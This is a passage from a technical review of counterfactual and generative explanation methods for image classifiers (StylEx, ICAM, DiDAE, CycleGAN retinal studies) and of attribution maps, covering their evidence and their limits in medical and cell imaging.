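Take a set of face photographs in which the width of the smile, $s$, and the brightness of the lighting, $b$, vary independently, each following a standard normal distribution. One generator has a control for $s$ and another for $b$. A second generator has these controls instead:

$$u = \frac{s + b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{s - b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

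The second generator's controls are also independent and standard normal, so it makes exactly the same faces as the first, equally often. But increasing $u$ both widens the smile and brightens the lighting. We therefore can't tell from photographs alone which generator has the right controls, no matter how many we collect.

The mixed controls would mislead an auditor. Since $s = (u + v)/\sqrt{2}$, a classifier that responds only to smiles responds to both $u$ and $v$. The auditor finds two controls that matter, sees the brightness change with each, and concludes that brightness matters. (A careful auditor might notice that $u$ raises the brightness and $v$ lowers it, although both widen the smile.)

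Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this problem is general. Any two or more independent features with a probability density can be recombined in infinitely many ways so that each new number depends on every old feature, while the distribution of images stays the same. The same kind of freedom allows the smile translator to swap glasses too. Correlated features make the problem worse in practice. In the drawings, color and shape never vary separately, so the data contain no example of what a separate control for each should do.

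Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets with 50 random seeds per setting. The random seed and the strength of the penalty that encouraged separation seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. They leave open the possibility of separating features without labels, because real images may have structure that a network with suitable built-in assumptions can exploit. But the resulting controls would depend on those assumptions and aren't guaranteed to match the features a classifier uses.

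### StylEx

*Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) builds on StyleGAN2, an image generator that seems to separate features well. StyleGAN2 makes images from a long list of style coordinates, which adjust the patterns in each of its layers, and earlier researchers had noticed that a single coordinate often controls a single visible feature. However, a generator trained only on images may have no coordinate for the features that a particular classifier uses, so the paper's method, StylEx, uses the classifier when training the generator.

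An encoder $E$ compresses a photograph $x$ into a code. StylEx appends the classifier's output $C(x)$, converts the result into style coordinates, and uses the generator $G$ to rebuild the photograph as $x' = G(E(x), C(x))$. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{adv} + \mathcal{L}_{reg} + \mathcal{L}_{rec} + D_{KL}\big[C(x')\,\|\,C(x)\big]$$

The first term is the usual adversarial loss, the second keeps the generator's response to its code smooth, and the third penalizes differences between the photograph and its reconstruction. The fourth is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that grows as the classifier's outputs on the two images differ more. If the classifier detects disease in a photograph of a retina, it should still detect disease in the reconstruction, so the generator can't leave out the small signs that the classifier relies on.

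Mertes and colleagues' classifier loss rewards the generator for changing the class, while this loss rewards it for preserving the class. Rewarding preservation is probably safer, but the generator still receives the classifier's gradients, so it could still produce faint adversarial patterns.

After training, a search called AttFind looks for the coordinates that matter. To find features that push images towards class $y$, it takes a set of images that the classifier assigns elsewhere, moves each style coordinate $s$ up and down ($d = \pm 1$), and measures

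$$\Delta[x, s, d] = C_y(\tilde{x}) - C_y(x)$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the altered image and $C_y$ is now the classifier's raw score for class $y$, before conversion to a probability. AttFind averages this over the images and keeps the coordinate and direction with the largest effect, ignoring any coordinate that raises the score in both directions. It then sets aside the images for which that one change had a large effect and repeats the search on the rest. This stops ten variations on one dominant feature from filling the list.

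To explain a classifier's prediction for one photograph, StylEx can show the features that individually affect the prediction most, each in its own altered image. When no single feature is enough to change the predicted class, it can add changes one by one, always choosing the most influential remaining feature, until the class flips. In one example, three changes to an image of a leaf classified as sick each move the classifier's output slightly, and together they flip the prediction to healthy. For a classifier of cats and dogs, the top features included eye shape, whether the mouth was open, and whether the ears were pointed or dropped, though nobody had labeled these features.

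### Testing the separated features

Lang and colleagues tested whether people could recognize the top six features for each of four classifiers. Participants saw two animations of one feature changing, then picked which of two further animations showed the same feature, so guessing would score 50%. The study compared StylEx with a method that takes an ordinary StyleGAN2 and picks the coordinates that differ most between the labeled classes. Participants were right 96% of the time with StylEx and 78% with the comparison method for a classifier of perceived gender, 98% and 85% for perceived age, 92% and 91% for diseased leaves, and 93% and 65% for cats and dogs.

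A second group described the most prominent change in one to four words. For every StylEx coordinate except one, all the descriptions shared a word, and everyone wrote "glasses" for the age classifier's top feature. This is good evidence that people can see and name the changes, but weaker evidence that each coordinate changes only one feature, because participants reported only the most prominent change. A coordinate that always added a few gray hairs along with the glasses would pass both tests.

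The other main test asked how often changing at most ten features could flip the classifier, on 1,000 randomly chosen images:

| Classifier | Ordinary generator, coordinates chosen by label | Ordinary generator with AttFind | Full StylEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Perceived age | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Sick leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Perceived gender | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |
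| Wild cat species | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cats and dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |

The low numbers in the first column are evidence about the fourth premise. Those coordinates differ most between the classes, yet changing ten of them rarely changes the classifier's answer. So a feature can distinguish the classes without defining them, in real photographs as well as in drawings of circles and squares. Part of the gap is expected, because AttFind selects coordinates for the same effect that the test measures.

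Training the generator with the classifier made almost no difference for faces but was necessary for retinas. Without the classifier, the generator drew only healthy eyes, so no search could have found the signs of disease. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten features flipped the classifier's decision for only a quarter of the images, and flipping 94% took 40 features. When a flip needs 40 changes, no single feature explains it well, although the individual scores still show which changes had the most influence.

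Van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, found StylEx hard to reproduce because of its computing demands and missing details, and they couldn't get the original training code. Another team, in a replication with the same title, had to rewrite the method from scratch.

### Separating the class from everything else

In *ICAM*, Bass, da Silva and colleagues (2020) attempted a coarser separation during translation. Their system gives each brain scan two codes. The content code should hold what both classes share, such as the folds of a particular person's brain, and the attribute code should hold what distinguishes the classes. To enforce this, a discriminator learns to predict the class from the content code, and training changes the content encoder until the discriminator fails. A classification layer also learns to predict the class from the attribute code.

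To translate a scan, ICAM keeps its content code and replaces its attribute code with one from the other class. If $z^c_x$ is the content of scan $x$ and $z^a_y$ is an attribute code from the other class, the map of changes is

$$M_x = G(z^c_x,\, z^a_y) - x$$

The attribute code can come from a real scan or from random sampling. When sampling, ICAM draws codes until its classification layer assigns one to the desired class. Repeating this gives many translations of the same scan, so one can map the average change and how much it varies between samples.

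Bass and colleagues could check the maps unusually well because some patients had been scanned before and after they progressed from mild cognitive impairment to Alzheimer's disease. The difference between the two scans showed what had changed in that person's brain. ICAM's maps had a correlation of 0.68 with these changes in one direction of translation and 0.65 in the other. An earlier translator, VA-GAN, scored 0.65 in the only direction it supports, though it had 931 subjects to train on here, compared with 5,778 in its original study. In a test with simulated brain lesions, ICAM scored 0.44 and 0.33, compared with 0.38 and 0.27 for the translator it builds on.

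These results show that ICAM finds the disease, but the features of the disease still change together. Shrinking tissue and enlarged ventricles (the fluid-filled spaces in the brain) both belong in the attribute code, just as color and shape both would for the drawings. ICAM also trains its own classification layer and can't explain an existing classifier. Even its own layer might not use all of the attribute code, because the content discriminator pushes every difference between the classes into that code, whether or not the layer needs it.

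### Necessity and sufficiency

Once a feature has its own control, "the classifier uses it" can still mean two different things. Removing the feature may take away the classifier's answer, or adding the feature may produce it. Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, measure these separately. Let $a$ mean that an image has the feature and $\hat{a}$ that it lacks it, and let $y$ and $\hat{y}$ be the classifier's positive and negative answers. Then

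$$\text{NEC} = P(\hat{y}_{A \leftarrow \hat{a}} \mid a, y), \qquad \text{SUF} = P(y_{A \leftarrow a} \mid \hat{a}, \hat{y})$$

The arrow in the subscript means that someone sets the feature to that value. Necessity is the fraction of images with the feature and a positive answer that would get a negative answer if the feature were removed. Sufficiency is the fraction of images without the feature and with a negative answer that would get a positive answer if the feature were added.

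Suppose an age classifier labels 50 people with glasses as old. Removing the glasses changes the label for 10 of them, so the necessity of glasses is 10/50, or 0.2. The classifier also labels 200 people without glasses as young, and adding glasses changes the label for 120 of them, so the sufficiency is 120/200, or 0.6. Adding glasses is often enough to change the label to old, but most of the people with glasses who are labeled old also have gray hair or wrinkles.

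Together, the two scores distinguish the four classifiers of drawings, which no translation could do. These are the scores for the color blue when the positive answer is class B:

| What the classifier assigns to class B | Necessity of blue | Sufficiency of blue |
|---|---|---|
| Anything blue | 1 | 1 |
| Anything square | 0 | 0 |
| Only blue squares | 1 | 0 |
| Anything blue or square | 0 | 1 |

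Alipour and colleagues used six named features, such as blond hair, baldness and heavy makeup, to explain a classifier that labels faces as attractive or not. They trained a small network to shift the code of a StyleGAN2 image so that an attribute classifier would detect the requested feature, with a penalty for moving the code too far. To check the method, they first explained a simple model with known weights. Features with large negative weights, such as baldness, had high necessity scores when increased, meaning that adding them often removed a face's "attractive" label. Features with large positive weights, such as youth, had high sufficiency scores. The ranking therefore made sense, but the test used only 200 generated faces.

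The scores depend on how well each edit isolates its feature. In the example images, other features sometimes change along with the intended one. Alipour and colleagues partly defend this as realistic, since features go together in real faces, but they admit that their method doesn't separate the effects well. If adding a mustache also makes the jaw heavier, the mustache's score includes the effect of the jaw. The researchers also had to name the features beforehand and assume they were independent. One could avoid the naming by computing the same scores for the coordinates that StylEx finds.

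### Disentangled diffusion autoencoders

Newer methods take their controls from large pretrained networks. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, introduced one in January under the name DiDAE, and Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, published an extended version in October. An existing network such as CLIP turns an image into a representation $z$. A "dictionary" supplies directions $v_k$ in the space of representations, and an edit moves the representation along one of them:

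$$z' = z + \delta_k v_k$$

A diffusion model trained to turn representations back into images then renders the result. It also uses a second code from the original image to supply what $z$ doesn't determine, such as pose and layout. DifCluE edits images in a similar way, but its autoencoder learns its own codes, while DiDAE leaves the pretrained network unchanged.

Any of three methods can produce the dictionary. With labels, Procrustes alignment rotates a set of perpendicular directions to match the named features as closely as possible. Without labels, singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions along which the representations vary most, and a sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions but uses only a few to represent each image.

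The versions differ in how far they move. To explain a classifier, both first approximate it with a linear score $w^\top z$ (plus a constant in the October version). The January version then moves along $v_k$ until that score has the same size and the opposite sign:

$$\delta_k = \frac{-2\,w^\top z}{w^\top v_k}$$

If the score is 2 and $w^\top v_k$ is 0.5, the step is −8. If the classifier barely responds to the direction and $w^\top v_k$ is 0.05, the step is −80, which may lead far outside the range of real images. The October version instead moves to the highest or lowest value that the direction takes in a set of real images. This seems clearly better for an audit, because changing an irrelevant feature should not flip the classifier. The January formula exaggerates such a feature until the approximate score flips anyway.

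DiDAE is fast because it doesn't need to run a search for each image. The January version made about 64 counterfactuals per second on Bender's synthetic squares, up to 3,200 times as many as SCE, the smoothed search described earlier. The October version made 48 per second on the squares, 14 on faces and 0.35 on tissue samples, between 17 and about 2,400 times as many as SCE. At the October speeds, testing ten features on each of 1,000 faces would take DiDAE about 12 minutes and SCE nearly six days.

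Bender and colleagues tested a classifier that detects blond hair and was trained on photographs in which nearly all the blond people were women. To measure separation, they used another network to score each face for blondness and maleness. Sparsity is 100% if an edit changes only one of the two scores and 0% if it changes both equally. Diversity compares two edits of the same face, and is 0% if they change the scores in the same proportions and 100% if the changes are perpendicular, as when one edit changes only blondness and the other only maleness. The first row shows a diffusion autoencoder that moves each image straight across the classifier's boundary.

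| Method | Flips classifier and distilled copy | Diversity | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction per classifier | 53.6% | 0.0% | 20.8% |
| ACE | 25.0% | 20.1% | 46.7% |
| SCE | 96.5% | 22.8% | 29.5% |
| DiDAE | 58.9% | 71.8% | 61.1% |

An edit with a sparsity of 61% changes the second feature a little under a fifth as much as the first, while an edit with a sparsity of 21% changes it nearly half as much. DiDAE separates the two features best here, but it flips the classifier's prediction far less often than SCE does, partly because of that separation. This classifier relies on both hair and sex, so when only one changes, the other still favors the original class. A method that changes both at once flips the prediction more often, but its edits are less informative.

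The comparison gives DiDAE an advantage, as Bender and colleagues acknowledge, because the scoring network learned from the same labels as the dictionary. DiDAE had received one direction for blond hair and one for being male, so it was not discovering unnamed features. On tissue samples, where the dictionary came from a sparse autoencoder trained without labels, DiDAE's diversity was 7.9%, still the highest of any method tested. Its sparsity was 31.5%, and two older methods did better on that measure.

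The unlabeled SVD dictionary shows the rotation problem from the start of this section. On the synthetic squares, it found one direction for the square's brightness and one for the background's, but the two directions for position each mixed horizontal and vertical movement. Bender and Morik note that these mixed axes are as valid as horizontal and vertical ones. Sparse dictionaries can do better when each image contains only a few of many possible features. On images that each showed about four of 1,000 three-digit numbers, switching off one direction removed one number and left its neighbors in place. However, the encoder had learned to recognize exactly those numbers, and the researchers kept an edit only if a second encoding confirmed that it had switched off the chosen direction and no others.

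### Whether the directions belong to the model

StylEx's coordinates come from its generator, and DiDAE's directions come from a dictionary built without the classifier. In both methods, the classifier only selects from the available features. In StylEx, the classifier's influence on which features are available varies. When Lang and colleagues left the classifier out of training, the face results barely changed, so the generator would have had those controls anyway. The retinal results, however, depended entirely on training with the classifier.

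DiDAE makes the division especially clear, because the classifier and the dictionary can use different networks. In one test, a classifier built on a network called DINOv3 separated fireboats from lifeboats, and the directions came from a public dictionary for CLIP. The researchers had filtered the training images so that a jet of water predicted "fireboat". DiDAE edited the images along candidate directions, ran the real classifier on the results, and counted a flip only if encoding the new image again confirmed that the intended direction had moved. The direction for water jets came first. In the representation alone it seemed to flip 444 images, of which 109 flipped the real classifier and 92 passed the final check. Another direction, which automatic labeling had named "hertfordshire", went from 309 apparent flips to 4. (Bender and colleagues also use such edits to repair classifiers.)

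This is strong evidence that the classifier responds to water jets, but it doesn't show that the classifier contains anything corresponding to a water jet. It might respond to any white streaks against a dark background. A classifier's response to a direction shows only that the direction overlaps with something the classifier uses, and $u$ and $v$ both overlap with a smile. Bender and colleagues make a similar point when they call DiDAE "a lens, not a source of semantics". Edits can also mix features that the directions separate. For example, moving along a single direction for railway tracks often rearranged the whole scene.

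A feature can matter to an audit even if the classifier has no internal unit for it. If adding or removing a water jet changes the class, someone deploying the classifier needs to know, whichever network supplied the direction. But the audit can find only features that some direction in the vocabulary controls, and a feature that several directions share may appear as several vague features, each with a modest effect.

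Training the generator or dictionary several times from different random seeds would help expose accidental directions. If glasses turn up every time and an odd mixture of hair and lighting turns up once, the mixture is probably a product of that training run. Agreement between runs would be weaker evidence about the classifier, because generators of the same design share biases.

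## Turning a visible change into a tested finding

When StylEx makes a cat's ears more pointed, anyone can see what has changed. The fifth premise, that a person reads the change correctly, is harder to satisfy when the model has learned something experts don't know, because nobody can recognize the right answer by looking at the altered images. The best remedy is to define a measurement that captures the change and test it on real images, as Narayanaswamy and colleagues did in their retinal study.

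### A network that outperformed retinal specialists

In *Predicting optical coherence tomography-derived diabetic macular edema grades from fundus photographs*, Varadarajan, Bavishi and colleagues (2020) trained the network to predict whether an eye was diseased from a flat photograph of the retina alone. They used 6,039 photographs from a hospital in Bangkok, each paired with a three-dimensional scan of the same eye. They labeled an eye as diseased if the scan showed that the center of the macula was at least 250 micrometers thick.

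Doctors who screen such photographs look for hard exudates, the yellow deposits, near the center of the macula, but these are an unreliable sign of edema. Varadarajan and colleagues cite one study in which only 42% of patients with exudates had edema on a scan, and another in which a third of the eyes with edema had no exudates. On 1,033 new photographs, the network detected 85% of the diseased eyes and correctly identified 80% of the healthy ones as healthy. Three retinal specialists detected about as many diseased eyes (82% to 85%) but correctly identified only 45% to 50% of the healthy ones.

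To find out where the extra information was, the team cut circles of different sizes out of the photographs and trained a new network on the circles of each size. Circles centered on the fovea gave an AUC of 0.75 with a radius of only a quarter of the diameter of the optic disc, the bright spot where the nerve leaves the eye. With a radius of one disc diameter, the AUC was above 0.85, about as good as with the whole photograph. Circles centered on the optic disc needed a radius of 2.5 disc diameters before the AUC passed 0.8, presumably because the larger circles included more of the macula.

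Each circle had its own newly trained network, so this experiment shows only where the photographs contain information about edema. The original network could have used other regions, but it would be odd if it did not use the most informative one.

### Amplifying a faint change

Narayanaswamy and colleagues wanted to know what the network had learned from the scan-based labels that the same design hadn't learned from doctors' readings. They studied a simpler version, which had an AUC of 0.85. The version compared with specialists had also been trained to predict other facts about the patients, which raised its AUC to 0.89.

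Besides giving their CycleGAN a direct path for copying pixels, they built each generator as a residual network, which learns a correction to add to its input. Roughly, the translation of a photograph $x$ is

$$G(x) = x + r(x)$$

and leaving the photograph alone only requires $r(x)$ to be zero. The generators therefore learned to copy quickly, and training could then concentrate on the subtle differences between diseased and healthy eyes. The differences turned out to be too subtle to see. Applying the translator again to its own output, to get $G(G(x))$ and so on, adds another correction each time. If the corrections are similar, four passes make the change about four times as large.

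To check that the passes were moving the eyes towards the other class, the researchers ran the separately trained prediction network on 200 photographs, about half of them diseased. They translated the diseased eyes towards health and the healthy eyes towards disease, and computed the AUC with the original labels:

| Number of translations | AUC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.804 |
| 1 | 0.374 |
| 2 | 0.180 |
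| 3 | 0.130 |
| 4 | 0.106 |

An AUC of 0.5 would mean that the network could no longer distinguish formerly diseased eyes from formerly healthy ones. A perfect exchange of the two classes would give an AUC of 1 − 0.804, or 0.196. One translation moves the AUC more than halfway from 0.804 to 0.196, and two move it slightly past 0.196. After four, the network ranks a formerly healthy eye above a formerly diseased one 89% of the time, so it separates the translated eyes more cleanly than it separated the real ones. The final images exaggerate the differences between the classes, which makes them useful to look at.

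Repeating the translation works only if the translator is imperfect. If a generator perfectly satisfied CycleGAN's optional identity loss and its first translation was convincing, a second pass would change nothing. Narayanaswamy and colleagues' objective doesn't include that loss. Repetition also amplifies everything the translator does consistently. If each pass made the whole photograph slightly redder for no good reason, four passes would make that look like a finding too. And from the second pass on, the generator takes its own output as input, which it never did in this direction during training.

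### Testing the brightness of the fovea

Repeated translations towards disease added hard exudates and brightened the fovea, and translations towards health did the reverse. Doctors hadn't been looking for the change in brightness, but it makes anatomical sense. The fovea is a pit, and Narayanaswamy and colleagues believe darkening it accentuates the dip. Swelling would make the pit shallower, and the labels recorded the thickness of the retina there.

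They then tested the idea on real photographs, with no generator involved. They drew ten concentric rings around the fovea and computed the average red, green and blue in each, which reduces a photograph to 30 numbers. From these numbers, they trained a linear classifier and a small neural network to predict the scan-based diagnosis. They did the same with a single yes-or-no feature, the presence of hard exudates, and with both together:

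| Input | AUC, linear classifier | AUC, small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Ring colors | 0.724 | 0.763 |
| Presence of hard exudates | 0.741 | 0.741 |
| Both | 0.814 | 0.822 |

The ring colors predict edema about as well as exudates, the sign doctors have traditionally used. Combining the two works better than either alone, so much of their information is different. The full network, working from the pixels, scored 0.847, which is 0.106 higher than exudates alone. Adding the ring colors to exudates closes 0.081 of that gap, or about three quarters.

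Someone looked at the translations, described the change as "the fovea gets brighter", and turned that description into a measurement, which predicted a diagnosis made with a different instrument. This is a strong result about eyes because the description could easily have failed that test.

This test is somewhat less specific than it sounds, because the 30 average colors capture more than the brightness of the fovea, including the overall tint of the retina. Exudates are yellow, so a large patch of them near the fovea also changes the ring colors. The yes-or-no feature doesn't record how many exudates there are or how close they are to the center, so some of the improvement may come from that information in the rings. A single number, such as the brightness of the fovea relative to its surroundings, would have tested the hypothesis more directly. The same rings around another part of the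 retina would have been a useful control.

### Whether the network uses it

Narayanaswamy and colleagues describe their features as accounting for the network's performance. This is true in the sense that a classifier with these features predicts edema nearly as well as the network. But two classifiers can be equally accurate for different reasons. Suppose each is right about 80% of eyes and their errors are unrelated. They would agree on 68% of eyes (64% where both are right and 4% where both are wrong). If both used the same features in the same way, they would agree on almost every eye, including the ones they got wrong. The study reports how well each classifier predicts the diagnosis but not how often they agree, which would have been easy to compute from the same data.

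The translations also can't show whether the network uses the fovea, because they change the fovea and the exudates together, just as color and shape changed together in the drawings. The falling AUC shows only that the network responds to at least one of the changes. A direct test would be to brighten or darken only the fovea in real photographs, leave any exudates as they are, and run the network. This edit is simple enough to make without a generative model.

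Even so, the network probably uses something close to the brightness of the fovea. It performs much better than it could using only the presence of exudates, so it must be using something else, or at least more detail about the exudates. The area around the fovea is the most informative part of the photograph, and a translator that never interacted with the network changed the fovea consistently. Each of these facts has another possible explanation, but the network's use of the fovea's brightness is consistent with all of them.

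### Turning StylEx images into hypotheses

Exudates are so conspicuous and familiar that a less patient observer might have stopped looking after noticing them. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, give this risk as a reason to prefer StylEx to CycleGAN. StylEx shows each feature changing in its own animation, so the most striking one can't hide the others. They applied StylEx to eight classifiers for photographs of the retina, photographs of the front of the eye, and chest X-rays, and asked a panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists to interpret the results.

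The researchers dropped the first 2,048 of the generator's 5,952 style coordinates, which tended to make coarse, unrealistic changes. They moved each remaining coordinate up and down by four standard deviations and counted how often the classifier's output changed by more than 0.15. They set the cutoff separately for each classifier so that about ten coordinates remained. One expert per type of image then chose which of these the panel would discuss. The panel watched five animated examples of each, along with the change in the classifier's output. Clinicians described what they saw, the social scientists added their notes, and everyone reviewed the literature before meeting to agree on an interpretation.

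Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, a summary of the same project, list four possible verdicts. An association could be known, known but in need of more statistical work, new, or probably due to confounding or another bias. These are some of the results:

| Prediction | Change that makes it more likely | Panel's interpretation |
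|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Spokes reaching in from the edge of the lens | Known |
| Smoker | Wider retinal veins | Known |
| High blood pressure | Narrower retinal arteries | Known |
| High blood sugar over recent months | Paler eyelid margins | Possibly new |
| Male | More visible vessels beneath the retina | Opposite of earlier research |
| Low hemoglobin | Thicker, denser eyeliner | Confounded by sex and age |
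| Black patient, from a chest X-ray | Lower collarbones | Probably confounded |

The known associations are a useful check on the method, because the generator was given no information about cataract spokes or veins. The eyelid finding is more tentative. The panel suggested that the paleness might reflect disease of the oil glands in the eyelids, which is more common in people with diabetes, but did not test this. The finding also comes from the weakest of the eight classifiers, which had an AUC of 0.70. Lang and colleagues had aimed for about 0.8 to be sure that a classifier had learned something worth explaining.

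The panel had better evidence about eyeliner. The classifier had also learned to predict sex, and adding eyeliner made it more likely to predict "female". Women tend to have lower hemoglobin and wear more makeup, so the classifier could have used eyeliner as a clue to sex. Collarbones sit higher in X-rays taken at a hospital bed, which made up 69% of Black patients' images and 76% of White patients' images in this dataset. This difference fits the classifier's association of higher collarbones with White patients. The panel had expected bedside X-rays to be more common among Black patients, who have higher rates of hospitalization.

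Another case shows how easily experts can explain a change in either direction. Many older people have a pale ring around the cornea. Clinicians who didn't yet know how the ring affected the classifier's prediction reasoned that older people have worse blood sugar, so a thicker ring should raise the predicted risk. When they learned that it lowered the risk instead, they proposed that the screening program that supplied the photographs had referred its sickest patients elsewhere, leaving relatively healthy older people. Plots of the data supported this. The second explanation may well be right, but the first had also sounded convincing. It would be sensible to have experts write down their prediction before telling them the direction.

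Even the direction of an effect can be reported inconsistently. In Lang and colleagues' results and tables, darker, overexposed X-rays raise the predicted chance of an abnormality, but their abstract and discussion attribute the effect to underexposure.

When choosing features for discussion, the experts also looked for clear, distinct changes that were physiologically plausible. Screening for plausibility saves time, but it makes the classifiers seem more sensible than they are and could discard a real discovery that looks strange. The experts couldn't describe or explain some of the clearly visible changes.

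Adding eyeliner to an image and watching the prediction change is an experiment on the classifier, and it shows that the classifier responds to something in the edit. It doesn't show what causes the diseases, and in that sense Lang and colleagues are right to emphasize that their method doesn't establish causes. The panel had to explain why the classifier's response would help predict the label, which requires evidence from outside the images.

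### Measuring the change in real cells

Cell biologists have a similar problem because cells in the same dish look different from one another, which can hide the effect of a drug or a mutation. Lamiable, Champetier and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing invisible cell phenotypes with conditional generative modeling*, removed this variation by giving a generator the same random starting numbers twice and changing only the condition, so that it produced the same imaginary cells under both conditions. They used no classifier to produce the images, so the results describe the two sets of images rather than what a classifier has learned.

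One experiment used blood slides from 200 people in Benin. All the slides looked free of malaria parasites under the microscope, but a DNA test had found an infection in half of the people. A simple network could tell the two groups' images apart with 74% accuracy. Standard software measured 172 features of each cell. About half of them differed significantly between the groups, but by so little that none stood out as the explanation. Translating images from uninfected to infected made some cells lose hemoglobin and gave others a spiky outline. It also removed specks of stain, which evidently had more to do with slide preparation than with malaria.

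Lamiable and colleagues then went back to the real slides and trained one network to recognize pale cells and another to recognize spiky ones, regardless of which group a cell came from. Both kinds were slightly more common in the infected group. This confirms that the observers read the generated images correctly. It doesn't show that the difference would appear in another 200 people, because the measurements came from the same slides that had suggested the hypothesis.

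A similar limit applied to neurons grown from the cells of a Parkinson's patient. One batch carried a mutation in the LRRK2 gene, and in the other the mutation had been corrected. The generated images showed more neurons and longer branches in the corrected batch, and measurements of real images agreed, with a difference of about 10% in the ratio of neurons to other cells. Further experiments would be needed to determine whether the mutation caused the difference or whether more cells had died or failed to mature in one batch for unrelated reasons.

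Generated images can also make an effect look more consistent than it is. One test used a drug that scatters the Golgi apparatus, a structure inside the cell, into small pieces. The drug changed the average size of the spots by 0.40 standard deviations in real images but by 1.08 in generated images, mainly because the generated images varied less. Someone who saw only the generated images would identify the effect correctly but expect it to be much more consistent in real cells than it is.

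### Findings that still need a separate experiment

It is hard to find a discovery from 2025 or 2026 in retinal or cell imaging that began with a translated image and held up in a separate experiment. Much of the newer work improves the generators and checks them against effects that biologists already know. In *DiffEx*, Bourou, Mahanta and colleagues (2025) replaced StylEx's generator with a diffusion model and looked for directions that each make the same kind of change in every image. They applied the method to breast cancer cells treated with latrunculin B, a drug that disrupts the protein actin. The directions that moved images towards the treated class removed cytoplasm, removed or clustered nuclei, and dimmed the color that marks actin. These are plausible effects of the drug, so the result supports the method but adds little to what biologists know about the drug.

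*Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (2026) altered images of colorectal tumors to change a classifier's predicted chance of microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair. Three other classifiers, each built on a different pretrained network, then shifted their predictions in the intended direction, so the changes are unlikely to be adversarial patterns specific to one classifier. But all three had learned from the same collection of tumor images. If the unstable tumors in it differed in staining, every classifier could have learned that difference, so the result still needs to be tested on new tissue.

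In retinal imaging, *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025) proposes diffusion-based counterfactuals for uses such as training doctors and educating patients. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (*AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, 2025) did look for something new, but used heatmaps instead of translation. They suggest that diabetic eye disease may affect the macula more in women, but say that the features behind their networks' predictions remain unclear and leave the idea for others to test.

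A separate test of the fovea's brightness might not need new patients. Varadarajan and colleagues had a second set of 990 photographs from the United States, taken with a different camera and matched with scans. Their network correctly identified 91% of the healthy eyes in this set, compared with 79% for human graders, and detected a similar share of the diseased ones. Narayanaswamy and colleagues measured the ring colors only in the Thai photographs. Measuring them in the American photographs would show whether the brighter fovea is a sign of edema in general or depends on one hospital's camera and patients, although only about 77 of the American eyes have the disease.

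## Comparison with attribution maps

The heatmaps that highlighted the macula in the retinal study were attribution maps, which score how much each pixel or region contributed to a model's output. They are more common than counterfactuals for explaining image classifiers, partly because they are fast to compute and need no generative model.

### How attribution maps work

Integrated Gradients, a widely used attribution method, compares an image with a baseline, usually a completely black image. Let $x$ be the image, $x_0$ the baseline and $f$ the classifier's score for a class. The attribution of pixel $k$ is

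$$\text{IG}_k(x) = (x - x_0)_k \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x_0 + \alpha(x - x_0)\big)}{\partial x_k}\, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1, the baseline fades into the image. The integral averages how strongly the score responds to the pixel along the way, and the factor in front multiplies this average by the pixel's total change. The attributions of all the pixels add up to $f(x) - f(x_0)$, the difference between the image's score and the baseline's.

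The map therefore depends on the baseline. Suppose a classifier's score is $f = 1 - x_1$, where $x_1$ is the brightness of one pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. If that pixel is black, the score is 1, and only that pixel determines it. But with a black baseline, the pixel doesn't change along the path, so its attribution is 0. With a white baseline, its attribution is $(0 - 1) \times (-1) = 1$.

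Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* that a black baseline can exactly match the sign of disease in real medical data. In recordings of pressure in the esophagus, for example, low values can indicate disease. Blurred images and random noise are common alternatives, but they don't resemble the classifier's training data, so its responses along the path may be unreliable.

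Grad-CAM, another common method, uses a late layer of the network. Each channel of that layer shows where a learned pattern appears in the image. Grad-CAM weights each channel by how strongly the class score responds to it, adds the weighted channels and keeps the positive values. Late layers have low resolution, so the map is coarse.

### What a map leaves out

An attribution map shows where the pixels that influenced the classifier are, while a counterfactual shows what would have to be different there to change the classifier's output. Sometimes the location is enough to identify the feature. If a classifier recognizes dogs by their leashes, a map that highlights the leash makes this fairly obvious. With other kinds of feature, even a perfectly accurate map doesn't show what about the highlighted region influenced the classifier.

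Color and shape are one example, because they occupy the same pixels. If a map highlights the red circle in one of the earlier drawings, the classifier could be using the circle's color, its shape or both. A sharp map might concentrate on the outline if shape mattered, but a coarse one wouldn't. Texture causes the same difficulty. Pneumonia makes lungs cloudy, and clear areas in the same places indicate health, so maps for the two diagnoses can look alike. Size is a problem too, since highlighting a heart doesn't show that it is too large.

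Attribution maps have the most difficulty when a model responds to a missing object. The Pacman agent went straight for a pill once the ghost had disappeared, but a map can't highlight a ghost that isn't in the image. Similarly, a collapsed lung can appear on an X-ray as a missing boundary.

Attribution maps have the advantage of coming from the classifier itself, applied to the real image. A translator may turn circles into squares because its discriminator rewards squares, even if the classifier does not use shape. So it makes sense to use the translation to show what could change and the classifier's gradients to find which of those changes affect the classifier's output.

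### Attribution between an image and its translation

Eckstein and colleagues did this in their 2021 paper. They trained a CycleGAN for each pair of classes, without the classifier, and replaced the blank baseline with the translated image. If $x_R$ is a real image of class $i$ and $x_C$ is its translation into class $j$, their version of Integrated Gradients is

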